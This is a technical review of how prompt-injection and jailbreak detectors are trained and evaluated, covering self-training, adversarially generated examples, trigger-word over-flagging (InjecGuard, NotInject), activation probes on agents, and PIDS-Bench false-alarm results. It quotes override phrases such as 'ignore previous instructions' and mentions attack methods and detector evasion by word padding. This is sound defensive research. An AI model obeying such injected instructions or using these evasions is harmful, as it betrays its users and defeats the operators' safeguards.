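The table shows results on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts.

| Detector | F1 | Area under precision–recall curve |
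|---|---|---|
| Before generated examples | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Generator also rewarded for high loss | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Second round of reward | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The first batch of generated examples improved the detector's ranking of prompts but lowered its F1 at the threshold in use. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. The detector had probably become more likely to flag prompts, since missed attacks fell from about 28 to 22 percent on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests. Ilin and colleagues do not report missed attacks and false alarms separately for ToxicChat, so this is an inference.

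The reward did not help, and a second round lowered both measures. Ilin and colleagues read the generated prompts and found that this was because the generator had started to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. A harmless question with an "unsafe" label and a score of 0.02 earns a reward of about 3.9, more than most real attacks could. The rule that discards the highest losses would have removed many of these mislabeled prompts, but the reward encouraged the generator to write them.

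*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by requiring each rewritten prompt to keep its original intent. An automated attacker rewrites both harmful and benign prompts until the current detector mislabels them or the attempts run out. The detector then trains on the original and rewritten versions with equal weight. It caught 95.0 percent of harmful prompts on average across nine test sets. A version trained on the same number of examples from a fixed dataset, which the final attacker generated, caught 89.6 percent. Adapting the examples to the detector as it changed seems to have helped, but this comparison leaves out false alarms, and the two versions trained on different prompts.

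### Self-training on ten months of prompts

JailbreaksOverTime contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. Around 3,000 of the jailbreaks use exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which exploits worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues sampled ten exploits, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing vote counts, and combined each with a harmful payload.

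A detector trained on the first month gradually became less accurate on this data. Its false-negative rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. Labelling every new prompt by hand would be expensive, so Piet and colleagues used self-training, which works as follows:

1. Train a detector on the first month of prompts, with human labels.
2. Let the detector label the next week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training set as if the labels were correct.
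4. Train a new detector on everything collected so far, and repeat.

This works as long as attacks change gradually. Suppose a new variant of a familiar role-play scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.5. The detector labels it an attack and retrains on that label. A stranger variant that would have scored 0.40 before retraining might now score 0.65. If the stranger variant had appeared first, the detector would have labelled it benign and trained on the wrong label.

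With human labels from only the first month, weekly self-training reached a true-positive rate of 99.7 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The table below shows the share of attacks caught under different conditions. The last column uses a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent for detectors that started with a month of labels and 0.3 percent for those that started with a week.

| First human labels | Later retraining | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at the lower rate |
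|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months, own labels | 96.3% | 95.5% |

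After a month of human labels, the detector's own labels were as useful for retraining as human ones. In the last month of data, monthly and weekly retraining both caught 99.7 percent of attacks, compared with 94.5 percent without retraining. Self-training helped less after only one week of human labels. At the 1 percent rate, it did slightly worse than no retraining, though most results come from single runs and the detector without retraining had a confidence interval of ±2 points.

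The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be in practice. JailbreakChat supplied only 76 exploits, so the same exploit often returns with a different payload. Once the detector has labelled an exploit correctly, later prompts that use it are easy to label. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not try to evade the detector.

These results don't test training order, even though the prompts arrive in date order, because each new detector trains on all the prompts accumulated so far. The dates matter mainly because the previous week's detector labels each week's prompts, an effect that disappears with human labels.

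### Uncertain prompts and unfamiliar attacks

To save computing time, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector on only the prompts it was least certain about. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.8 percent of attacks when retrained on all the data, 97.8 percent when retrained on the most uncertain half, and 96.8 percent when retrained on the most uncertain tenth. Both smaller sets gave worse results than no retraining, which caught 98.0 percent.

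The decline is a reason for caution about curricula that focus on borderline examples. GuardReasoner's second stage checks uncertain verdicts against labels from another source. In self-training, the detector labels the prompts itself, and it is most often wrong where it is uncertain. Adding confidently labelled prompts dilutes those mistakes. However, no version was trained on the same number of randomly chosen prompts, so part of the decline may come from having less data.

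Smaller models also gained less from their own labels. TinyLlama, about a third the size of the main detector, improved from 93.5 to 94.6 percent with its own labels and to 99.7 percent with human labels. A version that trained only a final classification layer on top of the frozen main language model fell from 96.4 to 95.6 percent with its own labels but reached 99.9 percent with human labels.

Attacks unlike anything in the training data are the hardest to detect. The self-trained detector caught only 14 percent of successful GCG attacks and 10 percent of successful attacks by AutoDAN, another automated method. In regular use, self-training would have added most of the missed attacks to the training data as benign examples.

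Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, Active Monitoring, which examines a prompt only after the language model has given a harmful answer. It separates the exploit from the payload, combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model complies. It caught 79 percent of successful GCG attacks and 51 percent of successful AutoDAN attacks. It can supply new training examples, but it cannot stop the first attack because it needs the model's answer.

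### Forgetting earlier attacks

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep old examples in the training set. Piet and colleagues retrain on everything collected so far, which takes more computation each week. Old exploits continue to appear throughout their ten months of data, so a detector that had forgotten many of them could not have caught 99.7 percent of attacks. Sangfor, a security company, also retrains from the base model on all the data it has kept, in a production system. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) covers six rounds of this retraining.

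HASTE adds missed attacks to a growing training pool and tests each new detector on held-out attacks from the original collection. Even the version that built new prompts only from missed attacks caught slightly more of every original attack type after round 5. This is good evidence that the detector did not forget the starting attacks, but Chen and colleagues do not retest the prompts generated in early rounds.

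Qi and colleagues ran that kind of test by pairing attackers from each stage with detectors from each stage. Later detectors resisted earlier attackers better than earlier detectors had. Each detector started from the previous one's parameters and kept training on both the original and rewritten wording of every prompt. The success rate of attack types excluded from training also fell, from 54 to 26 percent, so the detector was learning more than how to recognize the latest rewritten prompts.

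In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small detector on ten types of jailbreak in sequence. It caught 100 percent of the test prompts for each type, and they conclude that it retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But they tested each type only right after the update for that type. The result shows that the detector can learn each type, but not whether it still catches the first after learning the tenth.

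### Drifting toward flagging everything

Suppose a detector's training set starts with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and each round adds 500 attacks and no benign prompts. After ten rounds, attacks outnumber benign prompts six to one. If the detector adapts fully to this balance, a prompt that originally scored 0.5 would score about 0.86.

AdaptiveGuard, whose updates contain only attacks, shows how this can happen. After ordinary fine-tuning on about 50 examples of a new attack, the detector caught every test attack of that type, but its F1 on the original kinds of prompt was 0.80. A detector that flagged everything would also score about 0.80 on that test set, which has 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts, assuming that F1 refers to the unsafe class. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and freezes the rest, F1 was 0.85. LoRA seems to have limited the damage,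 but Yang, Fu and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate after either kind of update.

AdaptiveGuard's method of finding new attacks adds to the risk because it looks for prompts that differ from its training data, and a harmless prompt in an unusual style can differ just as much as a jailbreak. Only real jailbreaks triggered updates in the experiment, but in regular use harmless prompts could trigger them too, and the detector could learn to flag harmless prompts because they are unusual.

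To test the effect of benign examples, Qi and colleagues compared training their detector with disguised benign prompts, with benign prompts in their original wording only, and with no benign prompts. PIQA contains everyday questions about the physical world, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests that tend to cause false alarms.

| Benign prompts in training | False alarms on PIQA | False alarms on JBB-Benign |
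|---|---|---|
| Original and disguised | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Original only | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| None | 41.8% | 75.0% |

Removing benign prompts also raised the share of harmful prompts the detector caught, so a developer who measured only missed attacks would have chosen the worst version. Including benign prompts without disguising them was not enough either.

HASTE has both safeguards. Each retraining set contains equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and when the system alters attacks, it alters the benign prompts in the same way. False alarms fell in the versions that used missed attacks, as the earlier figures show. But in the version that used only unaltered starting attacks, false alarms rose from 29.6 to 36.5 percent after five rounds, despite the equal numbers. InjecGuard's developers use a more targeted safeguard, benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

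In JailbreaksOverTime, each week's new data includes both benign prompts and attacks, and benign prompts outnumber attacks by about five to one over the whole dataset. However, comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate cannot show whether all their scores have risen, because the threshold is adjusted for each detector. If they have, an operator who kept the same threshold could see more false alarms.

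Few of the benign prompts resemble attacks, either. Piet and colleagues took them from general chatbot conversations and left out the benign prompts in an existing jailbreak collection, because most of those came from forums about role-play and world-building. Harmless prompts of that kind are the ones a jailbreak detector is most likely to mistake for attacks, so false alarms on them could be far more common than 0.1 percent.

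## InjecGuard: training on benign prompts that contain attack words

InjecGuard, a prompt-injection detector from 2024, trains on harmless sentences built around words that an earlier version had learned to treat as signs of an attack. Training on these sentences cut its false alarm rate on prompts with such words from 36 to 13 percent and slightly reduced the number of attacks it missed. Doubling the number of added sentences reduced false alarms further but made the detector miss more attacks than it had originally.

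### The trigger-word shortcut

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the benign prompts in its training data. Prompt injections often contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", while everyday questions rarely use the word "ignore". A detector can therefore classify many training examples correctly by reacting to that word, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Li and Liu illustrate this shortcut with a detector from the security company Protect AI. The detector labelled the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" an injection, and its attention weights, which control how much each word influences the others, were concentrated on "ignore".

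A linear detector adds up one weight per word or phrase, so researchers can see the shortcut in its weights. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports high weights for "disregard", "directives" and "hidden" in one such detector. When a user asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, the detector gave the question a 0.72 probability of being an injection.

Harmless uses of attack phrases are common in some places. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of discussions on GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. Excluding text by AI review tools and repository owners left 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms. These included 53 coincidences such as "return exactly", 29 security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of injection detectors and similar filters. A detector that relies on trigger words would therefore be especially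 disruptive for people who work on security.

### NotInject

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts that contain trigger words. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then looked for large differences between the two ranks:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w).

R_b is the rank of word w among benign prompts and R_m is its rank among attacks, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word that ranks 50th in attacks and 5,000th in benign prompts has a difference of 4,950. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated how often the rest appear in attacks. This left 113 trigger words.

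GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu used the same model to check the sentences for hidden attacks and reviewed them by hand.

Every prompt in NotInject is benign, so a detector's false-positive rate on it is 100 percent minus its accuracy. The table converts the published accuracies into error rates, in percent, for the systems that Li and Liu tested in 2024. The last two columns use ordinary benign prompts and attacks from other test sets.

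| System | False alarms, 1 trigger word | 2 words | 3 words | False alarms, ordinary prompts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 65.4 | 6.5 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 92.9 | 96.5 | 65.9 | 8.5 |
| PromptGuard | 97.3 | 100 | 100 | 73.2 | 2.9 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 23.9 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 13.8 | 51.4 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.7 | 7.1 | 20.4 | 9.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 71.7 |
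| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 14.2 | 21.2 | 9.2 | 20.9 |
| InjecGuard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 22.6 |

Fmops, Deepset and PromptGuard flagged nearly everything in NotInject, but they also flagged most ordinary benign prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms. Reliance on trigger words is clearer in Protect AI's detector, which flagged 14 percent of ordinary prompts, 24 percent of prompts with one trigger word and more than half of those with two or three.

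The three levels differ in subject matter as well as in the number of trigger words. Technical questions rise from 16 of the one-word prompts to 41 of the three-word prompts, while everyday questions fall from 58 to 19. Some of the rise in false alarms could come from this change in subject matter. False alarms also rose from 4 to 21 percent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Li and Liu asked to identify injections.

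Handwritten rules can have the same weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a rule that matches synonyms of typical injection phrases. Adding it to a rule-based detector raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 of the 339 prompts, because the rule also matched harmless prompts, such as a request for the instructions to a chemistry demonstration.

### Finding the trigger words and retraining

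InjecGuard's training method looks for the words that trigger false alarms in the detector itself:

1. Train a detector on attacks and benign prompts from public datasets.
2. Give the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and no single token is an attack, so the detector should label all of them benign.
3. Collect the tokens that it flags.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences around random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and use a language model to check them for attacks.
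5. Add the sentences to the original data and train a new detector from scratch.

This is a form of hard-example mining that needs no existing collection of hard benign prompts. But it can only find shortcuts that a single token triggers. A detector that flags "system prompt" but neither word alone would pass the check.

Li and Liu list only 762 of the added sentences, presumably those that passed the check, in training data with about 61,000 benign prompts and 15,700 attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 435 of the attacks in 17 formats, such as emails, log files and web addresses, because the public datasets had few attacks in these formats.

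Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, renamed the detector when they published the peer-reviewed version of this work.

### False alarms and missed attacks before and after

The next table shows error rates, in percent, for different versions of the detector. The missed-attack rate in the last row is calculated from the published average over the three tests.

| Training | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, ordinary prompts | Missed attacks |
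|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8 | 21.5 | 29.8 |
| Also attacks in 17 formats | 35.7 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Also trigger-word sentences, retrained from scratch | 12.7 | 14.3 | 22.6 |
| Also trigger-word sentences, added by fine-tuning | 31.9 | 17.9 | 25.2 |

Training on attacks in new formats helped the detector catch more injections but raised false alarms on NotInject by 11 points. Adding the trigger-word sentences and retraining from scratch lowered all three error rates. Raising the threshold could not have reduced both false alarms and missed attacks, so the detector probably got better at ranking attacks above benign prompts. But Li and Liu report only one result per version, so the 1.5-point drop in missed attacks could be due to chance.

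The fine-tuned version comes closest to a test of training order. Li and Liu fine-tuned an already trained detector on the new sentences instead of mixing them into the data from the start. False alarms on NotInject fell by only 4 points, compared with 23 when they retrained from scratch. This is a reason for caution about curricula that save hard benign prompts for a final stage. But they do not specify how long the fine-tuning lasted or whether it included the earlier data, so training order may not explain the weaker result.

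They named their method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but whether it is free depends on how many sentences they add.

| Sentences generated | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, ordinary prompts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| 500 | 25.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 22.6 |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 14.0 | 28.9 |

Going from 500 to 2,000 sentences cut false alarms on NotInject by 18 points and raised missed attacks by 9, which may be partly because the detector gave lower scores to prompts in general. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it had the highest average accuracy on these same tests, 83.5 percent versus 83.2 percent for 2,000. The average weights trigger-word prompts and attacks equally, so an operator more concerned about missed attacks might prefer 500.

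Li and Liu also tried an existing technique that reduces a classifier's reliance on misleading words. It lowered false alarms on NotInject to 13.3 percent, almost as much as training on the trigger-word sentences did, but missed attacks rose from 24.1 to 34.5 percent. Words such as "ignore" are real evidence of an injection, so a detector that gives them less weight everywhere probably loses some of that evidence.

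The improvement on NotInject may overstate the benefit for real users. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the added training sentences from the same instructions, so the new detector may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. On hard benign prompts from another test set, PINT, false alarms fell only from 12.1 to 8.9 percent. Li and Liu also did not train a version with the same number of ordinary sentences from GPT-4o-mini, which would show how much the trigger words matter.

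InjecGuard's training data did not include NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts that contain attack words. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, added NotInject to the training data of a word-based detector, and its false alarm rate on NotInject fell from 65.2 to 0.6 percent. These rates correspond to 221 and 2 of the 339 prompts, so the test apparently used the full set, and the detector had probably trained on many of the test prompts. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in documents, emails and other content, F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.730. The area under the error curve stayed at about 0.90, so a different threshold might have recovered the lost F1.

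Later tests of InjecGuard are less favourable, but they do not isolate the effect of the trigger-word sentences. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the renamed detector caught 24 percent of injected instructions that take effect immediately and 47 percent of those that take effect only when a certain condition is met. Fine-tuning on similar attacks raised both figures to about 94 percent. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested InjecGuard on benign prompts built around NotInject's trigger words and on attacks designed to fit a particular application. It reports that InjecGuard misclassified 98 to 100 percent of both in five of six subject areas. Swapped labels are a plausible explanation, because reversing them would make the detector nearly perfect in those areas, but Kholkar and Ahuja do not discuss this.

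### Trigger words in 2026

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used NotInject to test eight guard models that look for harmful content. One of them was their own, LLaDA-Guard, which they designed to rely less on individual words. Instead of predicting a verdict directly, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the prompt's words and measures how well it can predict them if the prompt is labelled safe, and again if it is labelled unsafe. Its score for a prompt x is an estimate of

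s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe),

and it flags prompts with a score above zero. Suppose the word "ignore" is more probable under the unsafe label. The rest of a question about a compiler warning is probably more likely under the safe label, which can outweigh the suspicious word.

The table gives false-positive rates in percent. Each level has 113 prompts, so one false alarm adds about 0.9 points.

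| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.65 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.88 | 3.54 |
| Granite | 1.77 | 5.31 | 10.62 |

Granite's false alarms rose from 2 prompts to 12, while no other guard model flagged more than 4 prompts at any level. Granite's average confidence in these mistakes was only between 61 and 71 percent, so a moderately higher threshold would probably remove many of them. Llama Guard 4's three false alarms had an average confidence of 90 percent and would be harder to remove.

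A guard model that looks for harmful content is less likely than an injection detector to associate "ignore" with danger, so these low rates do not mean that injection detectors have overcome the shortcut. Llama Guard 3 also had almost no false alarms on NotInject in 2024, but it missed 72 percent of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests.

Words such as "kill" are a more relevant test for these guard models. PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard raised false alarms on 12 percent of these prompts and WildGuard on 23 percent. Lek and colleagues also tested LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary verdict-predicting model, but they do not give NotInject results for that version, so it is unclear whether the unusual scoring method explains LLaDA-Guard's zero false alarms on NotInject.

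### Clean twins and look-alikes

Detectors can also learn shortcuts unrelated to words. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The models worked as agents in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. After each step, the probe predicted whether the agent had just read an injection.

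Researchers usually train such probes only on conversations that contain an attack. They take the positive examples from the moment right after the agent reads the injection and the negative ones from other moments in the same conversations, so a probe can use position in the conversation as a clue. A classifier that received only seven numbers about position and text length reached an area under the error curve of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it had trained on.

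To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath matched attacks with two kinds of benign example. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's position and formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. In one task, the attack is an order for a bank transfer, written as if it came from the user, and the look-alike is a message in the same format about a rescheduled meeting. They also added other moments from conversations without attacks, and plain-text versions of the attacks, so that a detector could not identify an injection by formatting alone.

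The table shows the percentage of examples flagged at a threshold of 0.5 (median over six language models). Both versions use the same type of classifier. "New applications" are ones that were not in the probe's training data.

| Example | Familiar applications, before | After | New applications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| Look-alikes | 95 | 11 | 81 | 10 |
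| Harmless instructions to a person | 81 | 33 | 58 | 15 |
| Plain-text attacks | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

In familiar applications, the matched examples removed most false alarms and barely affected detection. But AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's account within each application, so the probe may have recognised some attacks by the account number. In new applications, detection of plain-text attacks fell by 31 points. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline, an earlier type of probe, caught 95 percent of these attacks but also flagged 70 percent of clean twins.

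Much of this loss comes from the 0.5 threshold. In new applications, the probe ranked plain-text attacks and clean twins slightly better than before, with the area under the error curve rising from 0.82 to 0.85. But its scores were lower overall, so more attacks fell below the threshold.

Other thresholds give mixed results for attacks that the agent obeyed. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the matched examples raised the share of these attacks caught in new applications from 69 to 82 percent. With a threshold based on normal outputs from the new application, the matched examples lowered the share from 82 to 74 percent.

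Kale and Vishwanath also ran a control that the InjecGuard experiments lack. In familiar applications, adding clean twins to the training data reduced false alarms on other clean twins from 57 to 22 percent, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions reduced them only to 45 percent. Matching the attacks therefore mattered more than just adding benign examples. Several attacks can share one twin, and false alarms were 22 percent when each twin appeared in training once for every attack it matched, compared with 30 percent when each appeared only once.

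The same training data helped a simple classifier that reads only the text of the latest tool output. In familiar applications, its false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81 to 4 percent, but its detection of plain-text attacks also fell, from 92 to 85 percent.

All the look-alikes in training used one attack format, and the benefit carried over only partly to others. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the probe flagged 49 percent of them in familiar applications, down from 92 percent without the matched examples. They suggest adding look-alikes in every attack format to the training data.

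## PIDS-Bench: when added benign examples fix one test and not another

InjecGuard's drop in false alarms may not carry over to real users' prompts, because its test prompts resembled the sentences added to its training data. *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors by Shire and Kim, can help check this because its hard benign prompts come from two sources. When Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign examples to a detector's training data, its false-positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent on prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent on prompts from public collections. Raising the detection threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector scored many of these harmless prompts as high as real attacks.

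### Written and public prompts

The benchmark has 1,472 hard benign prompts, all single messages in English. Shire and Kim created 600 of them for the test. Their guidelines called for features that resemble an injection, such as a mention of the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model), but no attempt to manipulate the model. These 600 prompts fall into eight groups of 75, including security lessons, analyses of attacks, guardrail designs and role-play.

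The other 872 come from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A topic filter selected prompts about security, system prompts, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. The selection used no detector, so the set does not favour prompts that a particular detector gets wrong. Most of the prompts, 664 of them, come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations with language models.

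Hidden attacks among these prompts would inflate the false-positive rate, so two annotators checked a sample of 200. The first, one of the researchers, judged 197 benign. The second, who did not see the first annotator's labels or any detector's results, agreed on 199 of the 200. Shire and Kim report a labelling error rate of 0.5 percent, counting only the one disagreement. Counting the three prompts the first annotator rejected would raise it to 1.5 percent, still far too low to explain a false-positive rate of 31 percent.

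The annotators agreed much less on which prompts were about security or AI. The first counted 129 of the 200, and the second usually applied a narrower definition. At least a third of the sample was therefore fairly ordinary, although the full set was meant to be hard.

### High F1 and frequent false alarms

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks. The detectors were a logistic regression on words and word pairs and two small pretrained language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, which they fine-tuned. They trained each detector with five random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives F1 on 3,918 held-out prompts and false-positive rates in percent, all at a threshold of 0.5.

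| Detector | F1, held-out prompts | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, public hard prompts | False alarms, written hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2 | 31.4 | 48.1 |

DeBERTa had the best F1 and still flagged almost a third of the public prompts. These rates come from a stress test, so they don't predict how many false alarms an ordinary chatbot would have, which depends on how often its users discuss security or prompting. The F1 scores don't measure how well the detectors catch attacks adapted to them, because the test attacks came from a fixed collection. In tests of the email detector by Hashmi and colleagues, an attacker who knew the model could hide attacks by repeating harmless words such as "please" and "design".

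DeBERTa's false alarm rate on the public prompts varied widely by source. It flagged 37.0 percent of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3 percent from OpenAssistant and 4.7 percent from Dolly. LMSYS-Chat-1M accounted for about nine in ten of these false alarms, so a different mix of collections would have given a very different average.

To find out why the detectors flagged these prompts, Shire and Kim marked the ones that contained phrases such as "act as a", "imagine you are" or "run the following script". DeBERTa flagged 59.1 percent of the marked prompts and 24.7 percent of the rest. The difference remained within a single part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so differences between collections do not fully explain it. But given the overall rate of 31.4 percent, only about a fifth of the public prompts had such phrases, and most of the false alarms came from prompts without them.

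The source of a prompt also had a smaller, separate effect, possibly because GPT-4o-mini had reworded every benign training example, while the LMSYS prompts in the test are verbatim. However, an unfamiliar source does not always cause false alarms. DistilBERT flagged only 0.2 percent of benign medical texts and 1.0 percent of financial ones from collections absent from its training data, though it flagged about 25 percent of legal texts.

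Formatting made false alarms even more common. Shire and Kim made three versions of each of 333 hard benign prompts. DeBERTa flagged 71.9 percent of the prompts when they appeared inside JSON (a data format that software tools often return), 79.6 percent when other text surrounded them, and 91.8 percent when they followed a prefix that imitated a system prompt. The last figure is the least certain because such a prefix might change the request, and no independent annotator checked whether it did.

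### Adding 419 benign examples

For the main experiment, Shire and Kim added 419 benign prompts with security-related language to the training data, which increased its size by about 1.5 percent. None of these prompts appeared in the test sets. They then retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa with the same five seeds and settings. The table gives false-positive rates in percent at a threshold of 0.5 and two F1 scores.

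| Measure | DeBERTa, before | After | DistilBERT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, written prompts | 48.13 | 0.10 | 48.43 | 1.23 |
| False alarms, public prompts | 31.44 | 31.01 | 46.06 | 38.99 |
| False alarms, both sets together | 38.25 | 18.41 | 47.02 | 23.60 |
| F1, held-out prompts | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, specialised subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

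DeBERTa's false alarms per run fell from about 289 to fewer than one on the written prompts, but only from about 274 to 270 on the public prompts, a change well within the variation between seeds. DistilBERT's false alarms on public prompts fell by 7 percentage points, but the drop varied so much between seeds that it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Shire and Kim call this pattern "provenance-sensitive over-defense", over-flagging that depends on where the benign prompts come from.

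The added examples did more than lower the detectors' scores overall. When Shire and Kim applied the thresholds chosen for the augmented detectors to the original detectors, false alarms on the combined set stayed close to their earlier level. A general drop in scores also would not explain well why false alarms nearly disappeared on one set but barely changed on the other. More likely, the detectors learned to recognise something that the added examples share with the written test prompts, such as their subjects, phrasing or style.

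More examples of the same kind did not help with the public prompts. Shire and Kim repeated the training with 100, 200, 300 and 419 additional examples and found no trend in either detector. The range was narrow, since even 419 examples are only about 1.5% of the 27,093 original prompts, but the result suggests that adding modestly more of the same material would not have closed the gap.

The obvious next experiment would be to add hard benign prompts from public collections to the training data, but PIDS-Bench does not include it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes how to interpret such a test. Researchers train a model on a small part of a difficult test set, then measure it on the rest and on the original test set. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the difficult set, the weakness probably lies in the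 type of model. The results for the written prompts fit the first explanation, because false alarms nearly vanished and F1 on ordinary held-out prompts stayed the same. For the public prompts, either explanation remains possible.

The added benign examples may have made both detectors slightly worse on the test in the last row of the table. This test contains medical, legal, financial and programming prompts, half of them attacks phrased in the vocabulary of the subject. F1 fell by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT. Before the examples were added, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.0 and 2.1 points, so these losses are small and uncertain. Shire and Kim do not report whether they came from missed attacks or false alarms.

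### Why another threshold does not help

Shire and Kim found that adjusting the threshold was not enough to fix the false alarms in detectors trained without the additional benign examples. No threshold they tried from 0 to 1 gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the held-out prompts and a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent on the public ones, for any detector or seed.

| Detector | Public prompts flagged at 0.5 | Lowest rate with F1 of at least 0.95 | Range over five seeds |
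|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 24.1% | Same result each time |
| DistilBERT | 46.1% | 27.7% | 12.3–38.8% |
| DeBERTa | 31.4% | 22.6% | 15.0–31.1% |

A detector with no false alarms on the held-out prompts would reach an F1 of 0.95 with a recall of about 90.5 percent, which means missing nearly one attack in ten. Even when allowed to miss up to one attack in ten, DeBERTa flagged more than a fifth of the public prompts.

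The distribution of DeBERTa's scores helps explain this. In one of the five runs, it gave 62.8 percent of the 1,472 hard benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1 percent a score of 0.9 or more. The remaining 5 percent, about 75 prompts, scored in between, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the verdict only on those and leave more than 470 false alarms.

The thresholds that Shire and Kim selected for DeBERTa show the same thing. For each seed, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a separate validation set, and these thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The average false-positive rate on public prompts was still 32.8 percent, almost the same as at a threshold of 0.5.

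A threshold above 0.9 would flag fewer harmless prompts, but it would work well only if nearly all the attacks scored above it. The search shows that they did not, since raising the threshold pushed F1 below 0.95 before it brought false alarms on public prompts down to 10 percent. If the search used the same 0.002 steps as the threshold selection, it could not distinguish between scores above 0.998, so a finer search might do somewhat better.

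Shire and Kim also checked whether the detectors were simply overconfident. They used temperature scaling, which turns a score p into a less extreme score p′ by dividing its log-odds by a constant T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) · log(p / (1 − p)).

The best value of T for DeBERTa was about 2, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91. This scaling roughly halved the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy. But temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of the prompts, so the error curve stays the same. The detector also flags exactly the same prompts as before, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

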